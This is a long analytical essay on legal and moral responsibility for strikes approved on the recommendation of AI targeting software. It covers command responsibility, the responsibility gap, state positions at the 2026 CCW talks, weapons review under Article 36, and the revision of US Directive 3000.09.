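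Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty through negligence, but the subordinates' underlying crime normally requires intent and knowledge. If everyone from the analyst to the general is careless but no worse, a court cannot convict any of them under command responsibility.

A commander can even benefit from keeping subordinates ignorant. Suppose trials have shown that one target nomination in ten is wrong, and the colonel withholds the results from the major. The major approves the strike in good faith and commits no crime, so the colonel cannot be held liable through command responsibility. The prosecutor would have to charge the colonel directly with committing the crime through an innocent person, and prove the colonel's own intent.

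Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is wider in one respect. It applies when a subordinate commits a "breach" of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol, and provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be". A careless failure to verify a target is a breach, even though it is not a war crime. An armed force could therefore discipline a colonel who had information that the major was not checking targets but did nothing. The Čelebići judges similarly said that a commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face military discipline, but not necessarily criminal liability.

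### Test results, error rates and stale data as notice

Software produces more written evidence of its failures than most human sources do. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, information that should alert a commander includes a misidentified target in a training exercise, a technical report of a defect and even a press report of erratic behaviour. A commander might also be at fault for failing to install an available update that would better distinguish civilian targets. In their view, a commander cannot plead a lack of technical expertise and must scrutinise the machine's output instead of assuming it is reliable.

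Spadaro rejects their theory of the machine as subordinate but reaches a similar conclusion about notice. The first malfunction may not result in a crime, because the operator did not expect it. After that, the operator and the superior know it can happen again, and the superior may have to take the system out of service until it is fixed.

But notice of a software fault is different from notice of a crime. Article 28 concerns what a commander knew, or should have known, about the conduct of *forces*. The colonel may learn from a trial report that one in ten of the software's nominations is wrong, but that does not show that the major will knowingly attack civilians, or even that the major will fail to catch the errors.

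The colonel's position changes if the major has read the trial report and the approval log shows the major still approving nomination after nomination within ten seconds, without opening the footage. The colonel now has information that a subordinate may be accepting a known risk to civilians. Like the ICTY's example of soldiers who drink before a mission, this information identifies no particular crime but gives the commander a reason to inquire. The case against the colonel would be strongest under the ICTY's rules, where recklessness can make the major's conduct criminal. At the ICC, a prosecutor would still have to show that the major met the stricter standard of intent.

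Staleness alerts, which warn that the intelligence on a target is older than a set limit, work in a similar way. An alert on a single file mainly puts the officer who sees it on notice, which is also relevant to the reported warnings before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A weekly summary showing that officers had overridden two hundred alerts would put their commander on notice about the officers.

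A commander may argue that the alerts were too numerous to read. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a court cannot infer actual knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or unmanageably large. That is fair to a commander who inherits a badly designed system, but less fair to one who heard complaints about the number of alerts and did nothing. Under the "should have known" standard, those complaints may themselves have put the commander on notice.

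Roff (2022) is more sceptical, arguing that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI-enabled autonomous systems carry out many tasks in an operation. She would replace it with a standard of "reasonability" and add "acquisition accountability" for the people who review weapons and validate their compliance. Her first claim is persuasive for a system that adapts to its surroundings in ways nobody predicted, but weaker for decision-support software with a measured error rate. A commander can know how often such software fails, and on what kinds of target, without knowing why.

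Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) offers a more practical test, although it too concerns autonomous weapons. Commanders should be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, explain them to their forces, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate the causes of unexpected behaviour. The duty to explain is especially useful for decision-support software, because a colonel who has told a major the error rate can no longer argue that the major was unaware of it.

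Commanders also change posts more often than armed forces replace software. International courts have generally refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that this rule undermines the purpose of command responsibility. Even under the present rule, a predecessor's reports can put a new commander on notice of future crimes. If the handover leaves out the software's error history, the new commander may lack that notice and wrongly escape liability.

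### Recommendations a commander cannot audit

An article published in 2026 on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives an AI-generated strike recommendation at 2.47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser. The officer asks whether the strike should follow the ally's standard or Australia's, puts an improvised question to the ally's staff, and approves the strike. It goes well, but the officer thinks about it for six months.

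The article says that Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". In the strict legal sense, this is usually direct responsibility, because the officer authorised the attack and the allied analysts, whom the officer can neither order nor discipline, are not subordinates. Command responsibility would concern the superior who assigned the officer to that role without a procedure. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies.

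After a bad strike, it is easy to overlook that superior, and the whole burden may fall on the final operator, which Small Wars Journal calls "accountability by default". Coalition software makes this worse because the ally may hold the test results, while the power to discipline the officer lies with the Australian chain of command.

The Cove article proposes five procedures that units could try. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each in turn. Staff would flag targets if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model had recently changed. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The legal adviser would work through five questions. Every AI-derived strike would leave a record for later review.

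Reading a score aloud gives the officer no new evidence and uses up some of the ninety seconds. The legal adviser's first question, whether the unit can identify a lawful target independently of the AI, is more valuable. The flags and reviews would do the most for command responsibility. A flag triggers a later review without stopping the strike, and the records from many strikes would go up to the formation's headquarters, where senior officers would find it hard to say that nobody had told them.

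### Proposals for a negligent-command offence

Spadaro reports proposals to extend superior responsibility to autonomous weapons by amending the Rome Statute, adopting a new treaty, or revising military codes and manuals in ways that might in time alter customary law. She opposes them, arguing that without a crime by a human subordinate, a commander could be guilty simply for being nominally in control, which conflicts with the principle of no punishment without guilt. She would prefer to ensure that a person has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible, so that the person's superior can be responsible too.

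Her objection is strong if the negligent colonel is charged with a war crime, but weaker if the charge is a separate offence of negligent command, which would punish bad supervision and carry a lower sentence. ICTY trial judges came close to this idea in the case of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian general. They described command responsibility as liability for the commander's own omission rather than for committing the subordinate's crime. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer that reading.

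Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law already makes negligent supervision a separate offence, with a maximum of three years in prison, but the offence applies only if a subordinate commits a crime under the code. It would not cover the superior of a major who was only careless. A new offence could close that gap by requiring an unlawful attack instead of a crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander neglected to do and that this contributed to the attack.

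American prosecutors have less need for a new offence because dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the UCMJ covers negligence and does not depend on a subordinate's crime. It could therefore apply to a colonel whose duties included supervising approvals. Spadaro also cites James Kraska's broader idea of "command accountability", which includes administrative and non-judicial measures.

### Which approvals put a commander on notice

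A commander who approves the rules, including how many nominations each officer must handle and what evidence an approval needs, has effective control over subordinates and the clearest notice of the conditions in which they work. If reports then show officers approving targets they have not checked, the same commander can change those conditions.

Approving the system produces better data on errors, but the person who holds that data is often outside the chain of command. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States maintains that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. Command responsibility does not cover all of these people. Even Buchan and Tsagourias, who read the doctrine broadly, exclude those who authorise a weapon for military use, because they lack effective control over its operation.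 Test results can put a field commander on notice once the commander has access to them. An armed force could make that notice easy to prove by requiring the commander to sign for the error rates before the software goes into use.

An alert on a target file, or a doubtful nomination, first puts the officer handling it on notice. The commander learns of it if someone compiles the alerts and the officers' responses into a report, or if the commander can see them directly. A superior usually learns little from approving the release about how carefully the earlier checks were done, but may learn a great deal from the damage assessment. Suppose a colonel learns on Friday that Monday's strike killed a family and that a major had ignored a warning. If the colonel leaves the major in place with the same quota, and the major knowingly attacks another home the following week, the colonel can no longer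 claim to have had no warning.

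## What makes a person morally responsible for a machine-assisted strike

Even if no court can convict the major who approved the strike on the phone repairers' house, or the colonel who set the pace, the victims' relatives can still ask whether either deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Targeting software can make both conditions harder to meet.

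### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator has that control, so one of them is at fault if it causes harm.
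3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither of them can foresee.
4. Neither therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to blame them.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility either, so nobody does.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The programmers could say that they built a system to make its own choices and warned that it might choose badly. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its targets. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

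Both philosophers were writing about machines that act on their own. With an AI decision-support system, a human orders the strike, so there is always someone who might be to blame. But a weaker version of the problem remains. A major who has two minutes, a confidence score and no footage controls whether the strike happens, but has almost no control over whether it kills soldiers or a family.

Matthias's argument is also less convincing for software that stays fixed after testing. Anyone who knows its measured error rate can foresee the harm in general terms, which is often enough for blame, as it is when someone fires into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit.

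### Replies to the argument

The military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that a human need not control a particular attack to be responsible for it, since someone decided to use the weapon. Sparrow had anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible on that basis. Whether it is fair depends on what the commander knew. A colonel who deploys software with a known error rate, and gives officers no time to catch the errors, has chosen to put civilians at risk from them. If the software had passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody could have expected, the colonel may be blameless.

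Some critics answer that deaths for which nobody is to blame are nothing new. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that engineers build bridges and other products to an accepted level of reliability, and that sometimes nobody is to blame when a product meets that standard and still fails. They thought the moral question was whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design.

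When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. A targeting cell with no computers can have it too, which weakens the claim that AI creates a unique problem but does not excuse armies for making the existing one worse. Thompson thought that individual officials could still be responsible for their own contributions.

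As another solution, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to the harm. This would ensure that somebody answers to the victims, much as a minister may resign over a department's failure. But it would not show that the person did anything wrong, and an armed force could pay someone to take the blame. The proposal works best if the person who accepts responsibility can also refuse to let the system into use, because a general who has that power and approves a system with a known error rate has made a real choice about the risk.

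### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for preventing a responsibility gap. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use can understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

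Changing a fact can test whether a system tracks the commander's reasons for sparing civilians. If the house were a repair shop instead of a command post, a system that tracks those reasons would call off the strike. The nominating software cannot do this if it only counts soldiers' phones, because both buildings produce the same pattern.

The major is part of the system too. If the major opens the footage, sees customers carrying phones in and out, and rejects the nomination, the system as a whole tracks the right reason, even though the software does not. If the major approves every high score, the outcome is the same as it would be without a human.

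A major meets the tracing condition by knowing the system's error rate, knowing which buildings the software tends to misidentify, and accepting that approving a strike means answering for it. If the colonel has hidden the trial results, the major does not understand the system well enough, but the condition may still be met because the colonel does. Responsibility then traces past the major, whose name is in the log, to the colonel who hid the results.

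One condition can therefore be met without the other. A cell that hits the wrong house may have failed at tracking even though the strike can be traced to the colonel. Tracing is also easy to satisfy formally, since it requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, who may be far from the strike. Substantive approval is a stricter test because the individual approver must be able to correct what the software misses.

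### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that the wrong person will take it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

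One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the public explanation centred on their error, although the panel had misled them.

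Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. The crew made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to this crew in an emergency.

The major, the one named in the strike log, could end up in the same position. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, suggest that telling an officer to stay alert may not be enough.

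Still, an operator who takes the blame sometimes deserves it. A major who had an hour, a working video link and the power to refuse, but approved the strike without looking, deserves much of the blame. The colonel may deserve blame too, since one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. To avoid creating a crumple zone, an investigator has to ask what the major could realistically have done, then ask the same about everyone who shaped those conditions.

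### How states describe the human's role

Governments have mostly debated this in connection with autonomous weapons, using phrases such as "human judgment" and "human control". These phrases help assign responsibility only if they specify which decision a person must make. For the major, it also matters whether they cover decision-support software.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up a review procedure for certain weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States deliberately leaves "appropriate" open. It may accept less real-time human input for a system that shoots down drones than for a loitering munition that circles over a city before attacking. That flexibility is reasonable for weapons, but an investigator could not use it to establish what the major had to decide.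 The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out targets to an operator, but it may not cover stand-alone software that sends nominations to a planning cell, because such software is not obviously a weapon.

At talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith is a low standard for an approver. The careless major met it by sincerely trusting the score, so the approval would fail only the requirement of "care".

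Even the existing American standard may change. Human Rights Watch's *US military's dangerous slide toward fully autonomous killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the human-judgment requirement for operators of autonomous weapons. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. According to Tan Jingjing's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, no new version had appeared by late September.

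The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Real-time supervision could satisfy this, but so could setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so the human decision can come well before the strike. This requirement does not cover decision support, but the policy's broader principles for all military AI include that human responsibility must be clearly established.

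China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that an acceptable autonomous weapon must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend it at any time. That standard requires a power to stop the weapon but does not specify who must check the target. China's category of unacceptable weapons is very narrow, covering lethal systems that, among other features, nobody can terminate once they have started.

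Russia also accepts that humans should control such weapons, but wants each state to choose how. The methods it suggests include limiting the type of target, the area and the duration of use, and being able to deactivate the weapon. A Russian commander could comply by setting those limits in advance, without seeing any individual target. Both countries' formulas concern weapons, so neither covers software that only makes recommendations.

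The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second limit is there because an object's use can change. A civilian bus that carried troops yesterday may be carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes.

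Under those rules an autonomous weapon could not attack the phone repairers' house, because a house can become a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. If software nominates the house and the major approves the strike, the proposed rules do not apply, even though the mistake would still kill the family. The ICRC addresses decision-support tools in other publications, arguing that they should help people make decisions, not replace them.

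### The text of the Geneva expert group

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore write possible rules without any state agreeing that they would be binding.

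The CCW GGE (2025) draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Supporters hoped such language would close gaps in accountability. The group's chair told Reuters in March (carried by ThePrint) that some states wanted new rules for this reason, while Russia and the United States thought existing law was enough. According to *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the draft also affirmed that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". This excludes the machine from Sparrow's list of candidates but leaves open which human is responsible.

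By July the draft was more detailed. The ICRC praised the draft's practical measures for human judgement and control, and its requirements that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Predictability and reliability would help the user foresee harm, and traceability and explainability would help an investigator with tracing.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after heavy cuts. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through deletions at the end of the talks. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) says the changes came in the final 15 hours and removed the phrase "predictable and reliable". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. According to Tan, each country brought about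 ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

The loss of the review requirement mattered most for accountability, because it specified a decision that a person would have had to make before an attack, after looking at what the machine had identified. Without that requirement, a state can more easily argue that a commander exercised judgement by choosing the area and the type of target in advance.

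The adopted text still refers to human judgement and control, but states disagree about what these references require. Turkey's delegate says in a UN transcript that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as disappointing but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

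Whether the text covers decision support depends on its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It defines one as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The current, looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, analysis software processes the data and a separate weapon attacks. Read literally, it might even cover sensors and software merely because they could contribute to such an attack.

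Ordinary decision support probably remains outside the definition, because a person must act before anything happens. But if any click counts as "intervention", an armed force could avoid the rules by adding an officer who approves everything. The word "capable" limits that tactic, since a system that can also run without the officer would still qualify. It does not help when the software cannot proceed without a click, however little thought the officer gives it.

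| Source of the wording | Which decision must a human make? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Judgement over the use of force, at an unspecified point | Only as part of a weapon system |
| United Kingdom, 2022 policy | None specified; setting limits beforehand may be enough | Not this wording, but broader AI principles do |
| China, 2022 position | Whether to suspend the weapon | No |
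| Russia | None specified; each state chooses the method | No |
| ICRC, 2026 proposals | None added; the proposals limit what the weapon may attack | No, but other ICRC work does |
| Geneva expert group, September 2026 | No required review of each AI-selected target | Probably not, unless it forms part of a weapon network that can act alone |

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's member states met from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw signs of wide support for international controls, including a 29 October vote in which 163 countries backed a resolution.

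About 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with states agreeing to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says the deal leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding.

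In the final hours, at about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the other phrase, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, but the wording better supports Løvold's view that it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move to binding rules.

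States discuss military AI more broadly in other forums, including the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military AI, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Before UN discussions in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that states may come to treat a program's probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. That warning describes the major's situation better than most of the Geneva debate does. Even a binding treaty in 2028 would probably leave existing law and national orders to govern the major's approval, unless states extend the talks beyond autonomous weapons.

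## Approving the system before it is used

Before the major can accept a nomination, an official must approve the armed force's use of the software that produces it. This is the first human approval behind a strike. The official is unlikely to face criminal liability for a later strike, but can demand test results and reject the software.

International law and American policy both require a formal check on weapons before they are used. It is less clear that either requires one for software that only recommends targets.

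### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. They consider its expected use rather than every possible misuse. They can also attach conditions, since a weapon may be lawful against ships at sea but not in a crowded city.

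The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish their reviews. The duty to review weapons falls on the state, so a missing review does not by itself make any official guilty of a crime. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Software that nominates targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute over whether it needs a weapons review concerns the words "means" and "method", which the Protocol does not define. On a narrow reading, they cover only the things that inflict harm and the ways forces use them, and nomination software would no more need a review than a map or a radio does. On a wider reading, selecting houses to bomb from patterns of phone use is itself a method of warfare, and the software that does it is part of the means.

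The wider reading better serves the article's purpose, which is to find legal problems before anyone uses the new technology in combat. Without a limit, however, it would require a review of every military computer. One workable limit is to review only software whose output is itself a proposal about whom or what to attack. This would include nomination software and exclude maps, but a program that summarises intercepted calls is a harder case.

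Even a state that accepts the wider reading may learn little from the review. If the reviewers assume that a careful officer will check every nomination and catch the software's errors, they can clear almost any software. A useful review has to examine the software together with the number of officers, the evidence they see and the pace at which they work.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rules on approving such technology are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by what they can do after activation. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

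The directive bans none of these categories. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The boundary between the categories can be unclear. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for the individual tanks, it is uncertain whether the operator selected those targets, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

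Classification also depends on how a force intends to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether it attacks. A change of policy could therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the drone.

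### Testing duties and signatures

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that any AI components are robust. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources, and the armed service must certify that operators have been trained.

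The directive allows for some errors, since its aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It gives no figure for those levels, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, at two separate points.

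| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
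| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

This procedure meets much of the test for substantive approval. The officials can refuse, and they have evidence from the Pentagon's own testers as well as the manufacturer. Their reasons are harder to establish because the directive does not require them to publish any, and the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

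Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

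The auto-fire mode of the Patriot air-defence system probably falls under the second exemption. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and Pentagon acquisition rules must require someone to document why the exemption applies. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but the separate testing duties still apply.

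### Why target-recommending software can fall outside

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so whether it covers software that recommends targets depends on what the software is attached to.

If the software is part of a missile launcher and points out possible targets to the crew, the launcher is a semi-autonomous weapon as long as the crew selects the targets. It must be tested and legally reviewed, but the three officials do not need to sign. If the same software runs on a computer in a planning cell and sends the major a list of houses, the directive probably does not apply. The same error may put the phone repairers' house on the list in either case. Just Security also finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose whole courses of action to a commander.

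Another difficulty is that the directive's definition of failure fits a stray missile much better than a persuasive false nomination. Its safeguards aim to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike on the house could be called unintended because the major never meant to attack a family, but the major did mean to strike that house, wrongly believing it was a command post. A test programme for decision-support software needs to count persuasive false nominations explicitly.

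Other American rules partly fill the gap. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for its AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout its life. The principles cover more than weapons, but they do not name officials who must approve a targeting program before its first use. The defence act for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

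### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not specify which of the directive's signatures or tests should change, so the drafters of the update had to decide how to reconcile the two aims.

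The memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Commanders remain accountable for meeting the obligations on those subjects, but the section does not mention strikes on the wrong target.

Two of the memorandum's less prominent orders could matter more for decision-support software. One set a 90-day deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems generally, and the other set a 120-day deadline for standard testing methods. Neither is limited to weapons, so both could apply to the software in the major's planning cell.

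In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day timetable and questioned whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks of revising the directive so quickly. Weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and an allied government might respond by withdrawing American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy that wanted the United States to lose that access could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an incident. Gallego also asked how the revision would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the existing directive may not cover.

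Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is a good argument about weapons that might malfunction and kill their own crews, but it is weaker for target nominations, because a false nomination wastes a bomb while civilians suffer most of the harm. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

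The 2023 text of the directive allows officials to approve autonomous weapons and does not require a human operator to be in the loop. A Pentagon official nonetheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision, since it could have done so without releasing the text. There seems to be no public report of a new version, so the 2023 directive is the latest version known to the public.

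The Pentagon is reorganising how it acquires such weapons. It aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and to speed up the adoption of drones. If the command also becomes responsible for testing its own purchases, the people judging whether a system is ready will answer to a commander whose job is to field it quickly. Using independent testers and requiring officials outside the command to sign off would reduce that conflict of interest.

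### The Senate defence bill

Congress could write parts of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove them alone. The draft annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would do this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that covered systems would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would codify the existing review process and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

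Supervision and termination matter most for a weapon already in the air, while the records would be more useful for nomination software. An investigator could see which data the software had used and that phone connections had put the house on the list. But a record of the software's logic does not show why the major agreed with it, so the approval log would still need the major's own reason.

If one unit found that the software confused repair shops with command posts, the repository would let later approvers check for the same fault before another unit received the software. That depends on people recognising and reporting errors, including mistaken nominations that an officer rejected before anyone was hurt.

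It is less clear how far the bill would reach beyond weapons. The committee's text largely follows a U.S. Senate bill (2026) by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would sort both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the human judgement they require. The Senate bill has two levels for weapons, one for systems whose failure would pose little or no risk to life and one for those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. NOTUS reports that the committee's version would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain those levels. Senator Adam Schiff's separate *HALO Act* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. The "or" makes this definition wider than the directive's, but it still describes a weapon system, so stand-alone software could fall outside it.

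The testing office would also need enough staff to do the work. The committee's text relies on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The bill does not appear to have become law. A vote to take it up in the Senate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to Legis1, which tracks Congress. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 that month (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a budget summary from mid-November, still cited it by its bill number.

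### What the first approver can know

In a trial, testers know which buildings are command posts because they chose or built them, so they can count how often the software flags an ordinary house and how often it misses a real target. After a strike, an error may go unnoticed unless someone investigates. The official who approves the system can therefore have better evidence of its general reliability than anyone later in the targeting chain.

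An error rate measured in one place can be misleading in another. Suppose testers try targeting software in an area with 100 command posts and 1,000 ordinary houses. The software flags 90 of the command posts and 10 of the houses, so one nomination in ten is wrong. The army then uses it in a city with 100 command posts and 10,000 ordinary houses. If the software flags the same share of each as before, it flags 90 command posts and 100 houses, and more than half of its nominations are wrong.

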